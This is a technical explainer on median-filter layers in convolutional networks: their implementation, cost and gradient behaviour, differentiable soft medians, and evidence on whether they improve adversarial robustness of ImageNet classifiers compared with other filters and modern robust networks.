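Liang and colleagues' full network also scored far higher than Fu and colleagues' method on BSD300, at 37.28 dB against 27.84 dB with half the pixels corrupted. But Liang and colleagues' network is much deeper, so this gap is weaker evidence for median layers than the comparison above. All of these experiments measured how well a network restored pictures corrupted by random noise. They show that median layers can help a network remove specks, but they do not directly test its robustness, because they included no adversarial attack and no classifier.

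### Writing the layer in code

Liang and colleagues published their median layer as a few lines of code for TensorFlow, a software library for neural networks. For each position in a channel, the code copies the surrounding k×k patch, finds its ⌊k²/2⌋ + 1 largest values, and keeps the smallest of those. With k = 3, it keeps the fifth largest of nine values, which is the median. The code repeats this for every channel and stacks the results.

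Two networks with a 2×2 median can behave differently, because a window with an even number of values has no single middle value. With k = 2, the same code keeps the third largest of the four values, which is the lower of the two middle ones. Another common convention averages those two. For a window of 0, 0, 9 and 9, the code returns 0 and averaging returns 4.5. Zeros are common after a ReLU, so keeping the lower value sets more of the feature map to zero than averaging does.

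The filter also needs a rule for windows that extend past the border of the feature map. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), which combines 3×3 filters on feature maps with adversarial training, gives a formula for the mean filter that covers only windows that fit inside the map. This shrinks a 28×28 map to 26×26. A denoising block adds the filtered map to the original through a skip connection, so the two must be the same size and the map needs padding. The TensorFlow code pads with zeros, which works poorly with a median. If the real values come from a ReLU, and so cannot be negative, the output at a corner is always 0, because five of the nine values in a 3×3 window are padding. Along an edge, three values are padding and the output is the second smallest of the six real ones.

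Padding with zeros matters little in a large photograph, but in a 7×7 map 24 of the 49 positions lie on the border. Repeating the outermost values instead avoids the false zeros, though each corner value then fills four of the nine places in its own 3×3 window.

### The running cost

Median filters are slow when the window is large. Sugy (2025), in *A Fast Parallel Median Filtering Algorithm Using Hierarchical Tiling*, points out that processing each pixel independently takes time proportional to at least k² per pixel, because the program must read the whole k × k window each time. The classic remedy is to keep a histogram and update it as the window slides. But a histogram needs a bin for every possible value, or 256 bins for 8-bit pixels and 65,536 for 16-bit ones. Feature maps usually hold 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so this remedy is impractical inside a network.

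Weiss calls sorting networks the most efficient known technique for fairly small square windows, and his own method becomes faster only at a radius of about 8 to 12 pixels. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which puts two values in order. The median of three values, for example, is max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c)). Because the sequence doesn't depend on the values, sorting networks suit graphics processors, where groups of threads carry out the same instruction together and slow down if they have to take different branches.

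Sugy describes a way to find a median without fully sorting the values. For nine values, the method starts with any six and discards the smallest and largest. The smallest cannot be the median because five others are above it, whereas the median of nine has only four above it. The same argument rules out the largest. The method then adds the seventh value and again discards the smallest and largest, and does the same after adding the eighth. The median of the two remaining values and the ninth is the median of all nine.

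Neighbouring windows also overlap, so a program can sort their shared values once. Two 3×3 windows side by side, for example, share six of their nine values. Sugy's method extends this idea by dividing the image into progressively smaller tiles and sharing work at each level. On a current graphics processor, it applied a 17×17 median to all three colour channels of a 30-megapixel photograph in 2.2 milliseconds, three times as fast as the previous best. For the smallest windows, reading the image from memory and writing it back limited the speed, rather than finding the medians.

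The denoising blocks of Xie and colleagues use 3×3 windows, the smallest size. The four blocks compute about 1.5 million medians for one 224×224 photograph. Even an inefficient sort that compares every pair of values in each window needs 36 comparisons per median, or about 54 million in total, while the 1×1 convolutions in the same blocks need about 822 million multiplications.

A simple implementation can still use a lot of memory, because copying out the patches multiplies the data by nine. The patches for all four blocks would fill about 1.7 gigabytes with 32-bit numbers and 32 photographs per processor, the batch size Xie and colleagues used. Their adversarial training would also repeat the copying at every PGD step. A dedicated routine like Sugy's avoids storing the patches, but for training it would have to record which of the nine values was the median at each position, since the gradient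 passes back through that value alone.

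## Why is it hard to train a network through a median filter?

Backpropagation trains a network by working backwards from the loss and multiplying by the derivative of each operation along the way. A median filter has no weights to adjust, and the layers after it train as usual. Any difficulty is in training the layers before it, because their gradients have to pass back through the filter.

### One value in nine

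Suppose the nine values in a window are all different and y is their median. A small enough change to any of them leaves the ranking as it was, so y stays equal to the same entry, xₖ. Therefore

∂y/∂xⱼ = 1 if j = k, and 0 for the other eight.

For a mean filter, ∂y/∂xⱼ = 1/9 at every position. The nine derivatives add up to 1 for both the mean and the median filter, so the median filter passes back as much gradient in total, but sends all of it to one value.

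When the filter moves one position at a time (a stride of 1), each input value is in nine windows. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss at output i, the gradient at input j is the sum of gᵢ over the windows whose median is xⱼ. An input is the median of one window on average, but the number can vary widely. In the repeating tile from earlier, whose filtered image is 50 everywhere, each 50 is the median of all nine windows that contain it. One input in nine therefore receives the sum of nine gradients, and the other eight receive none. A mean filter would give every input the average of nine gradients.

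The zero gradients come from the same property that makes the median resist outliers. For example, the median of 0, 1 and a third value t is 0 when t is below 0, t when t is between 0 and 1, and 1 when t is above 1. If t is an outlier at 5, small changes in t don't change the output. The derivative with respect to t is therefore 0, and the layer that produced t receives no gradient through this window for correcting that value.

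Liang and colleagues consider it an advantage that the gradient passes through the clean pixels and skips the specks. That makes sense when the specks are in the input image, because no weight in the network caused them. It is less convincing for adversarial perturbations, because the early layers amplify them and need to learn to amplify them less.

### Jumps and ties

The median is continuous, but its gradient jumps when a different position in the window becomes the median. If the median is 12.00 and the next value up is 12.01, raising the first by 0.02 raises the output by only 0.01 but moves the whole gradient to the position of the second value. The gradient is therefore accurate only for steps smaller than the gaps between adjacent values in the ranking, which are small in smooth regions of a feature map.

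When several positions share the median value, the derivative may not exist, and the software has to choose a value to use in its place. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, studied the same choice in max pooling. For four equal values, standard libraries send the whole gradient to the first, while another rule sends a quarter to each. Rules that kept the gradient small gave similar test accuracy, but rules that inflated it could make training unstable. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, and the Adam optimiser both reduced the problem.

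Ties at zero are more serious. If a ReLU has set five of the nine values to zero because its inputs were negative, the median is zero, and no small change to those inputs can alter it. Whichever zero the software picks as the median, the ReLU's derivative there is 0, so the gradient stops.

A median filter often passes back no gradient when activations are sparse. If each position is active independently with a probability of 20%, only about 2% of 3×3 windows have the five active values that a median needs to pass any gradient back. A maximum needs only one active value, and about 87% of windows have at least one. Real activations tend to cluster, which should raise the 2% figure, but the median will probably still pass gradient back in far fewer windows than the maximum.

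### Why max pooling is easier

Jumps in the gradient alone are a poor explanation for the difficulty. Max pooling also selects one value per window, and both its gradient and ReLU's have jumps, yet networks train through them without trouble. Blusseau (2024), in *Training morphological neural networks with gradient descent*, makes this point about morphological layers, which compute maxima or minima of their inputs after adding learned offsets. Smoothing these layers does not seem to solve every training problem.

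A maximum passes gradients through sparse activations, and it also keeps rising as training raises the selected value. Among the values 1 to 9, raising the 9 by five units raises the maximum by five, but raising the 5 by five units raises the median only to 6, because the old 6 becomes the median. If each training step raises the currently selected value by one unit, the maximum gains five units in five steps, while the median needs fifteen because five different values have to reach 10. The median's disadvantage is probably smaller in a real network, where one change to the weights moves many values at once.

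Blusseau's analysis of step sizes supports the same conclusion. In a layer of maxima where each output has its own offsets, the gradient is exact only up to a certain step size, and only outputs that need to decrease impose this limit. With a median, outputs that need to increase impose a limit as well.

Designers also use max pooling in ways that make training easier. When its windows do not overlap, each input belongs to only one window. When they do overlap, the same input may affect several outputs, and Blusseau has no tie-breaking rule that provably works in that case. Blusseau also expects a network with many such layers to be harder to train than one with a few, but networks seldom have many max pooling layers. According to *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret, 2022), the early image networks AlexNet and VGG had several, many modern ResNets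 have one, and some other networks have none.

Networks that rely on selection throughout train badly. *Correlational Training of Morphological Neural Networks* (Fotopoulos and Maragos, 2026) compared conventional networks with morphological ones, which are built from maxima and minima. With ordinary backpropagation, the morphological network reached 62.5% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, against 98.2% for a conventional network. Its maxima and minima were already softened, so smoothing had not solved the problem.

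Fotopoulos and Maragos then changed the rule for updating the offsets. The new rule favours an input whose value varies across a batch in the same direction as the desired change in the output, even if that input is never selected as the maximum. Accuracy on MNIST rose to 95.3%. The result shows how much a poor training signal can reduce accuracy, but the rule does not transfer directly to a plain median filter, which has no offsets to update.

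### Networks with medians that did train

Xie and colleagues say in passing that training networks with median filters is "an open problem", but they don't explain why. They report no difficulty training their own median networks. On ordinary photographs, a ResNet-152 with four median blocks reached 78.79% accuracy, against 78.91% without them, a difference they do not consider significant. The adversarially trained version also worked.

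In Xie and colleagues' networks, a skip connection carries the gradient around each filter. Liang and colleagues' networks have no such bypass, but they still reached a lower training loss with median layers than without them. Two of those layers filter the raw image, so they have no weights before them and cannot block the gradient to any weights. The gradient did have to pass through the other median layers to reach the earlier convolutions.

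*Soft-Median Choice* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that a sound recognition system with an ordinary median layer "cannot converge well" and performs poorly. The paper gives no scores for that system, so it is hard to judge how badly the system did.

These results contradict the open-problem remark if it means that such networks cannot learn. The remark is easier to defend if it means that nobody could predict when they would learn. The successes and the failure differ in task, architecture and filter placement, and none of the three studies isolates the effect of the median's gradient by keeping the filter and changing only its backward pass.

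### What the rest of the block contributes

Xie and colleagues tested which parts of their denoising block matter, but they used Gaussian non-local means rather than a median filter. The table gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet under PGD.

| Denoising block | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 55.7% | 45.5% |
| Without the 1×1 convolution | 52.1% | 36.8% |
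| Without the skip connection | Did not train | Did not train |

Without the 1×1 convolution, the block adds the filtered map to the original at full strength, and the network cannot adjust the balance between them. Under the 10-step attack, this version did slightly worse than a network with no blocks, which scored 52.5%. Without the skip connection, training was unstable and the loss did not fall.

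The finding in the last row concerns non-local means, not medians. Non-local means mixes values from the whole feature map, so a network without a bypass may lose information about where features are. A 3×3 median moves each value by at most one position, and Liang and colleagues' networks trained without a bypass.

### A way around the filter

The bypass remains the simplest remedy. For a single channel with a 1×1 weight w, the block computes zⱼ = xⱼ + w·yⱼ, where y is the filtered map. The gradient at input j is then

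gⱼ + w · (sum of gᵢ over the windows whose median is xⱼ).

The first term gives every input a gradient. It also lets outliers bypass the median, so the filter loses its guarantee against sparse changes.

Zhao and colleagues built a wider version with 15 filters side by side. Their window lengths run from 1 to 57 time steps, and the network learns a weighted sum of the outputs. A filter of length 1 leaves its input alone, so it serves as the bypass. The filters themselves are softened medians, in which a value's weight is proportional to

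1 / ((xⱼ − m)² + ε),

where m is the exact median and ε is a small constant. As ε shrinks to zero, the result approaches the median.

Softening seems to have mattered less than the bypass. Zhao and colleagues used an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections of sound events. On the validation recordings, without any later smoothing, the network scored 38.5% with no filter, 33.9% with a single softened filter of length 7, and 40.6% with the full set of 15. The full set also included several window lengths, so the bypass may not account for all of the improvement.

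The placement of the filters mattered even more. The same set scored about 30% when Zhao and colleagues applied it to the network's final predictions. They think this happened because the filters removed errors before the loss was calculated, so the earlier layers never learned to avoid them.

### Differentiable sorting

Sorting a list is the same as multiplying it by a permutation matrix, in which every row has a single 1 that picks out one value. The middle row picks out the median. Differentiable sorting replaces the 1 in each row with positive weights that add up to 1, so several values contribute and all of them receive some gradient. *Learning Cascade Ranking as One Network* (2025) traces the idea to NeuralSort, which Grover and colleagues introduced in 2019. Cuturi and colleagues recast sorting as an optimal transport problem the same year, and Prillo and Eisenschlos introduced a lighter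 method, SoftSort, in 2020.

In SoftSort, the middle row is a softmax of the distances from the exact median m:

wⱼ = exp(−|xⱼ − m|/τ) / Σₖ exp(−|xₖ − m|/τ), with output Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ.

The temperature τ sets the softness. When τ is near zero, the output is the median. When τ is very large, all the weights are equal and the output is the mean.

*LapSum* (2025) finds a soft median in a different way. It looks for the number t at which

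Σⱼ F((t − xⱼ)/τ) = 4.5,

where F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When τ is tiny, each term is 1 for a value below t and 0 for a value above it, so the sum counts the values below t. The median has four values below it and contributes one half itself, which makes 4.5.

An equation of this kind also arises from an optimisation problem. The median is the number t that minimises Σⱼ |xⱼ − t|. Rounding off the corner of the absolute value, by using τ·log cosh(u/τ) in place of |u|, gives a smooth problem whose solution satisfies

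Σⱼ tanh((xⱼ − t)/τ) = 0.

This is the LapSum equation with a slightly different S-shaped curve. Differentiating it with respect to xⱼ gives the gradient of the solution:

∂t/∂xⱼ = sⱼ / Σₖ sₖ, where sⱼ = 1 − tanh²((xⱼ − t)/τ).

A program can therefore find t with any numerical solver and compute the gradient of t from one formula, without storing the solver's steps. Some median-based convolutions solve a related problem by repeatedly computing a weighted mean. *Neural Disjunctive Normal Forms for Learning Exact Rank Filters* (Marcondes, Alves and Hashimoto, 2026) derives the same gradient formula for every order statistic and needs only four steps of Newton's method to find t.

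Both kinds of soft median are less exact and less resistant to outliers than the true median, but in different ways. The next table uses the dark patch with a speck at its centre. The other eight values lie between 11 and 14, and τ is 10 in both soft filters.

| Filter | Output with a speck of 22 | Output with a speck of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.3 | 39.2 |
| Exact median | 12 | 12 |
| SoftSort weights | 12.7 | 12.2 |
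| Tanh equation | 13.1 | 13.5 |

Neither soft filter's output keeps rising with the speck's value up to 255, as the mean does. With SoftSort weights, a moderate outlier shifts the output more than an extreme one, because it is still close enough to the median to carry weight. In the tanh equation, the speck's term cannot exceed 1, so its effect levels off but does not shrink as the speck gets brighter.

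SoftSort's output falls as the speck's value rises from 22 to 255, so some of its derivatives are negative. Adding the same amount to all nine values adds that amount to the output, so the nine derivatives must sum to 1. If some are negative, their absolute values sum to more than 1, and a well-chosen ℓ∞ perturbation changes the output by more than its own size. The exact median never magnifies such a perturbation. The tanh version doesn't either, because all its derivatives are positive.

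Inside a network, the effect of a fixed temperature τ depends on the scale of the features. *Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization* (2025) proves for a minimal case that weights like SoftSort's change when all the values are multiplied by the same number, even though their order stays the same. Multiplying a feature map by 10 has the same effect on the weights as dividing τ by 10. Training can therefore sharpen or blur the filter by rescaling the layer before it.

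Computing time is a smaller concern. *Fast LapSum* (2026) notes that many differentiable sorting methods are iterative or take time proportional to the square of the list's length. This matters when sorting a million scores, but a 3×3 median has only nine values and needs only one row of the matrix.

A designer could also imitate the median with ordinary layers. *The Median is Easier than it Looks* (2026) shows that a ReLU network can approximate the median with a fixed number of layers and a width proportional to the number of inputs. One component keeps the values inside a chosen interval and sets those further than δ outside it to zero. Its weights can be as large as 1/δ + 1, so a sharper cut-off (a smaller δ) requires steeper slopes, which is a drawback in a network meant to resist small changes.

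### Keeping the exact median and changing only its gradient

Researchers were training rank filters, which output the value at a chosen rank in the sorted input, long before deep learning. In *Morphological Networks*, Wilson (1989) described layers of weighted rank-order filters with their own training procedure. He reported that hidden-layer weights could be trained as quickly and easily as output-layer weights. In 1992, Salembier adapted rank filters by defining the rank implicitly through sign functions.

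In 1998, Pessoa and Maragos combined a rank filter with a linear filter and trained the two together. They kept the exact rank filter but replaced its gradient, which reaches only one position in the window, with a smooth, bump-shaped one spread across it. Their later paper, *Neural networks with hybrid morphological/rank/linear nodes*, extended the approach to whole networks trained by backpropagation and applied these networks to handwritten characters. The linear filter works much like a bypass, so two of today's remedies, a smoothed gradient and a linear path alongside the filter, were in use two decades before Xie and colleagues' remark.

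The modern name for using one function forwards and another backwards is straight-through estimation. With t as the soft median, the layer computes

y = t + stop(median(x) − t),

where "stop" tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it differentiates. The two t's cancel in the forward pass and leave the exact median, with all its outlier resistance. In the backward pass, only the gradient of t remains.

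The straight-through trick gives an incorrect gradient. The update follows the slope of a function that the network does not compute, so it may fail to lower the loss. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2026) describes another problem. When a program multiplies two straight-through functions, the gradient of each is multiplied by the exact value of the other, so it disappears again if that value is zero. The paper's solution is to apply the trick once to the whole product.

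Marcondes and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that is missing for the larger networks. They trained small stacks of rank filters to remove salt-and-pepper noise from two sets of 28×28 images, keeping the forward pass exact and varying only the gradient. Each filter subtracts a learned offset from the value at every position before ranking the values, so it has parameters to train, unlike a plain median.

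The smoothed gradient gave a higher average score than the exact gradient in all 40 combinations of network, dataset and noise level. For a single median filter on MNIST with 10% noise, the averages were 26.9 dB and 25.4 dB. Scores for that filter varied by 1 dB or more between training runs, so the consistent improvement across settings is better evidence than the difference in any one setting.

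In a second experiment, Marcondes and colleagues trained 256 minimum filters, combined by a maximum, to find blood vessels in photographs of the retina. With the exact gradient, 75% of the offsets never changed during training, compared with fewer than 0.1% with the smoothed gradient. Many of the most active filters trained with the smoothed gradient took the shape of short line segments that fit the vessels.

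These networks contain no convolutions, and a plain median has no offsets that could get stuck. The experiments therefore show that a sparse gradient can slow learning, but not how much it does so in a denoising block, where the bypass already supplies a gradient to every input. In adversarial training the difficulty arises twice, once when the weights are updated and again when PGD differentiates through the same filter to find its perturbations.

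## Did median filtering improve robustness in the ImageNet experiments?

Networks with median filters were more accurate under the main white-box attack that Xie and colleagues ran. Against black-box attacks, though, the median did no better than a control block without a filter, and the study's best-known figures are for non-local means. A harder attack later removed most of the robustness of a denoising network from the same study.

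### Training and attack

Xie and colleagues compared the filters by adding four blocks of each kind to a ResNet-152 and training every version adversarially. During training, PGD could move each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, in 30 steps of one level. PGD started from the clean image in a fifth of the batches and from a random point within the limit in the rest. Training went through the ImageNet photographs 110 times, which took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors even without added blocks.

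The test used the 50,000 photographs of the ImageNet validation set. For each photograph, the attacker picked a wrong class at random and tried to make the network predict it. A photograph counted as correctly classified only if the network still gave the true label, so the attack also succeeded if the network predicted a different wrong class. PGD again took steps of one grey level, except in the 10-step attack, which used steps of 1.6 so that a pixel value could change by the full 16 levels. Xie and colleagues also tried three other gradient attacks and found PGD the strongest.

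### White-box results

| Network | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 without added blocks | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-152 with non-local means | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Most of this robustness comes from adversarial training. The best earlier result under a 10-step attack was 27.9%, from adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its perturbed copy. A plain ResNet-101 that Xie and colleagues trained reached 49.7%. The two systems differ in several ways, so this gap has no single cause, but it is far larger than the gain from any filter. Moving from ResNet-101 to the deeper ResNet-152 added 2.8 points, nearly as much as the 3.2 points from non-local means.

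Xie and colleagues show the median's white-box results only as a curve on a graph, for attacks of 10 to 100 steps, but the order is clear. All four filters (mean, median, bilateral and non-local means) did better than the plain ResNet-152 and both kinds of control block. The Gaussian version of non-local means did best, marginally ahead of the dot-product version. The median's gain over the plain network at 10 steps was therefore more than zero but less than 3.2 points.

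The network with non-local means had 45.5% accuracy at 100 steps, where the graph stops, and lost another three points by 2,000 steps. With more steps, the median network would probably have lost some accuracy too, and its lead over the controls might have changed.

### What the controls rule out

The null block has no filter but exactly as many weights as the median block. It did worse than every version with a filter, so the extra weights can't account for the median block's lead.

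A filter also lets each position draw on its neighbours, which a null block does not. Xie and colleagues' other control accounts for this by adding four standard ResNet bottleneck blocks, each of which reduces the number of channels, applies a 3×3 convolution and expands the channels again. Each block has about 6% more weights than a null block and can learn how to combine neighbours. These blocks helped, but less than any of the filters. This is the best evidence in the study that filtering itself is useful, because a fixed filter beat a learned convolution of almost the same size.

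The ImageNet results are weaker evidence for the median in particular, because the mean filter also beat both controls. A mean filter followed by a 1×1 convolution is linear, so an ordinary 3×3 convolution could reproduce it exactly. If plain averaging is enough to improve robustness, the median's ability to discard outliers may have contributed little.

Random variation in training could also affect the scores. Xie and colleagues report repeated runs for ordinary training but none for adversarial training. With 50,000 test images, the choice of images adds an uncertainty of only about 0.2 points to each score. Two adversarial training runs of the same network could differ by more than that, but measuring the variation would require repeated runs.

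As a rough calculation, suppose that the filters had no effect and that the six networks with added blocks (four filters and two controls) differed only by chance. The two controls would then take the bottom two places one time in 15, so this result is fairly good evidence that filters help as a group. The median alone would finish above both controls one time in three, so that result is hardly evidence that the median helps. Attacking the same networks with more steps would not strengthen the evidence, because the chance differences from training would remain. Retraining even the plain ResNet-152 would take about 6,700 processor-hours, which probably explains why the study has no repeats.

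### Black-box results

A filter can raise accuracy under PGD just by making the gradient harder for the attack to use. Attacks built without the defended network's gradient can partly check whether this happened. Xie and colleagues used the five best attack programs from the 2017 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, and counted a photograph as correctly classified only if the network gave the right label for all five perturbed versions. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 32 grey levels, twice the limit used in training.

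| Network | Accuracy against all five attackers |
|---|---|
| Winning defence of the 2017 competition | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152 without added blocks | 43.1% |
| With null blocks | 44.1% |
| With mean, median or bilateral filters | 43.6% to 44.4% |
| With non-local means, dot product | 46.2% |
| With non-local means, Gaussian | 46.4% |
| With Gaussian non-local means after every residual block | 49.5% |

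Xie and colleagues give a single range for the three local filters, so the median network scored somewhere between 0.5 points below and 0.3 points above the network with null blocks. They do not find the local filters convincingly better than the null block, and they conclude that non-local filtering matters more against these attackers.

We would expect a gain under white-box attack to vanish under black-box attack if the filter obstructed the attacker's gradient without removing much of the perturbation. This is plausible for the median, whose gradient is sparse and discontinuous. But the mean filter's results fall in the same range, and its gradient is smooth, so the median's gradient can't be the whole explanation.

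The larger limit may also matter. Changes of 32 grey levels could create patches of false activation too wide for a 3×3 window to remove, while non-local means uses the whole feature map. This is a guess, because Xie and colleagues did not measure the patches.

Only non-local means was tested with a denoising block after each of the 50 residual blocks. This added a further 3.1 points, and it is unknown whether more median filters would also have helped. A network of this kind, built on a different backbone, ResNeXt-101, won the 2018 competition with 50.6% against 48 unknown attackers, while the runner-up scored 40.8%. The winning network contained no median filter, so its win does not show that median filtering improves robustness.

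### Accuracy without an attack

Xie and colleagues also trained the networks on clean photographs only. The plain ResNet-152 scored 78.91%, and two repeat runs scored 0.05 points higher and 0.04 points lower.

| Added blocks | Change from the first plain run, in points |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck | +0.13 |
| Null | +0.15 |
| Mean | +0.01 |
| Median | −0.12 |
| Bilateral | +0.15 |
| Non-local means | +0.17 |

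Median filtering is the only addition that scored lower than the first plain run. Its score is just below the range of the three plain runs, but three runs are too few to establish a range, and the loss is 60 photographs in 50,000. In ordinary training, median filters barely lower the score and bring no benefit.

Xie and colleagues take this as support for their explanation that the blocks reduce noise in the features. On their account, such noise appears only when the input is adversarial, so the blocks don't help a network classify clean photographs.

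The paper's own figures for adversarially trained networks complicate this account. On clean photographs, the adversarially trained ResNet-152 scored 62.32% without blocks and 65.30% with non-local means blocks. The blocks thus added 3.0 points without an attack, almost the same as the 3.2 points they added under the 10-step attack. Accuracy under that attack was 84% of clean accuracy without the blocks and 85% with them. If that proportion had stayed at 84%, the higher clean accuracy alone would have produced about 2.5 of the 3.2 points. By the same calculation, it would have produced 1.9 of the 3.4 points gained at 2,000 steps.

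Much of the gain could therefore come from the network learning better from adversarial training, and less from removing adversarial noise at test time. Xie and colleagues report clean accuracy after adversarial training only for non-local means, so this calculation isn't possible for the median.

### A harder attack

ImageNet has many closely related classes, including more than 100 breeds of dog. An attacker who must get a beagle classified as a space heater has a much harder task than one who can settle for any other hound. Xie and colleagues followed earlier ImageNet studies in using random target classes, but their robustness figures depend heavily on that choice.

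In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested the published networks of Xie and colleagues with an untargeted attack. At each step, the attack raised the score of the highest-scoring wrong class relative to that of the correct class. It ran for 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points and counted as successful if any of these runs succeeded. To save computation, Qin and colleagues used only the first 1,000 test images.

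| Network | Limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under untargeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 16/255 | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| The same with denoising blocks | 16/255 | 66.8% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial training | 4/255 | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| The same with denoising blocks | 4/255 | 69.7% | 38.9% |

At the original limit of 16 grey levels, accuracy fell below 8% for every network that Qin and colleagues tested. The denoising network still led by 1.2 points, or 12 images in 1,000, which is about what chance could produce in a sample of this size. Accuracy this close to zero also leaves little room for any defence to show an advantage.

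Qin and colleagues doubt that 16 grey levels is a sensible limit, because they found changes in the perturbed photographs that a person would notice. In a picture of a bobsled, the attack had erased the kerb beside the track and added faint objects to the white background. If the attack removes or adds objects, a wrong answer is less clearly a fault of the network. This objection is fair, but it applies equally to the 7.5% figure as a measure of failure and the 55.7% figure as a measure of success.

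The comparison at four grey levels avoids the problem. Qin and colleagues trained both networks themselves, with a smooth substitute for the ReLU. The network with denoising blocks did worse by only eight images, which suggests that the blocks made no measurable difference. At this limit, the targeted attack produced its target class on at most 0.5% of the images, while the untargeted attack lowered the accuracy of both networks by about 30 percentage points.

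Changing the training method had a larger effect than adding the blocks. Qin and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the loss close to a linear function of the pixel values around each training image, which makes it hard for a network to appear robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. A ResNet-152 trained this way reached 47.0% accuracy at four grey levels, 7.3 points more than with ordinary adversarial training. At 16 grey levels, accuracy was 6.1% and the penalty gave no improvement.

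Xie and colleagues used non-local means by default, so this check probably tested that filter, not the median. The result is still a reason to expect less of the median, because the median did no better than non-local means in any of the original tests. No one has published results for the same untargeted attack on the ImageNet network with median filters.

### Filters in an attention network

Ma and Lian (2022) later tested both mean and median filters on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10 in *An Effective Fusion Method to Enhance the Robustness of CNN*. They put filters near the start of two networks, ResNet-18 and CIFS. CIFS uses channel attention to strengthen the channels most relevant to the likely labels and suppress the rest.

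Ma and Lian compared inserting the denoising module directly with multiplying the filtered map by the original. Multiplication turns the filter into a gate. If a false activation of 9 sits among zeros, the median there is 0 and so is the product, which removes the false activation. If the surrounding values are 1, the median is 1 and the product is 9, so the false activation passes through unchanged. The denoising block of Xie and colleagues lets the false activation through in both cases because of its skip connection.

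The detailed results cover only the mean filter. This table shows accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, after adversarial training with PGD attacks of 10 or 20 steps:

| Network | Trained with 10 steps | Trained with 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFS alone | 50.19% | 51.24% |
| Mean filter inserted directly | 50.58% | 50.85% |
| Mean filter multiplied | 50.85% | 51.81% |

Direct insertion of the filter raised accuracy by 0.39 points in one case and lowered it by the same amount in the other. Multiplying gave gains of about 0.6 points. Under shorter attacks, accuracy with the multiplied filter ranged from 0.13 points below CIFS alone to 0.79 points above it. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so each score has a sampling error of about half a point, and Ma and Lian report no repeated runs. For ResNet-18, they compare the two ways of adding a mean filter but give no PGD result for the network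 without the filter.

Ma and Lian tested median filtering only in CIFS and only against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step in the direction of the gradient's sign. The networks were trained with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and tested at limits of 8/255, 12/255 and 20/255. Ma and Lian report that inserting filters directly did not help CIFS and could weaken it, while multiplication improved the results.

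FGSM is an especially poor test of a median filter because it uses the whole perturbation limit in a single step, and the filter's gradient is accurate only for small steps. A median filter could therefore defeat FGSM but offer no protection against an attacker who takes small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. The study gives little reason to prefer the median over the mean, or to expect either to improve robustness much.

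### The most robust ImageNet networks today

*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) describes untargeted attacks with a perturbation limit of 4/255 as the most common test for ImageNet, and as harder to defend against than the targeted attacks used in earlier work. Scores on this test are not comparable with Xie and colleagues' 55.7%, which came from a larger limit but an easier kind of attack.

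In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) selected four leading robust classifiers and checked their accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table also includes the largest network, with about a billion weights, from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). All scores are for AutoAttack at 4/255.

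| Network | Weights, in millions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% | Reznik and colleagues |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% | Reznik and colleagues |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 | 83.9% | 71.0% | Wang and colleagues |

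Small differences in this table mean little because the test images differ. Wang and colleagues list a Swin-L at 59.6% on 5,000 photographs, almost three points below its score in this table.

These are standard architectures without median filters. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin are transformers. Even the ResNet-101 scores higher than the 38.9% that Qin and colleagues measured for a deeper ResNet with denoising blocks at the same limit. The comparison is rough because the attacks and images differed, but it suggests that better training can make up for the missing filter.

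Scale has brought the largest gains. Wang and colleagues, who include Cihang Xie, the first author of the denoising study, used plain vision transformers and focused on more data and larger models. Under a 20-step PGD attack, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone scored 53.0%. A larger ViT-H/14 also trained on DataComp-1B, which has about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web, scored 68.2%. To reduce computation, they did most of the training on small images with one-step attacks, then finished briefly with full-size images and three-step attacks.

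Architecture still affects robustness, but the successful changes have been of a different kind. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that the first layers, called the stem, significantly affect robustness. They replaced a stem that cuts the image into separate patches with a convolutional one.

The best filter in Xie and colleagues' tests, Gaussian non-local means, is a form of self-attention, which transformers apply in every block. But attention does not seem essential for robustness. ConvNeXt-L, which has no attention, comes within about two points of Swin-L. Wang and colleagues found that a ConvNeXt outperformed a vision transformer of similar size, 54.2% to 53.0%, when both were trained on ImageNet alone, and fell behind only with larger models and more data.

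One leading network modifies its feature maps in a way that resembles denoising. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top ImageNet entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, as a Swin-L with an added operation called MeanSparse, at 62.12%. MeanSparse removes small variations of a feature around its mean and keeps large ones. A median filter does nearly the opposite, since it removes values that stand out from their neighbours. Small variations are arguably the better ones to remove when an attacker can change every pixel, but only by a few grey levels.

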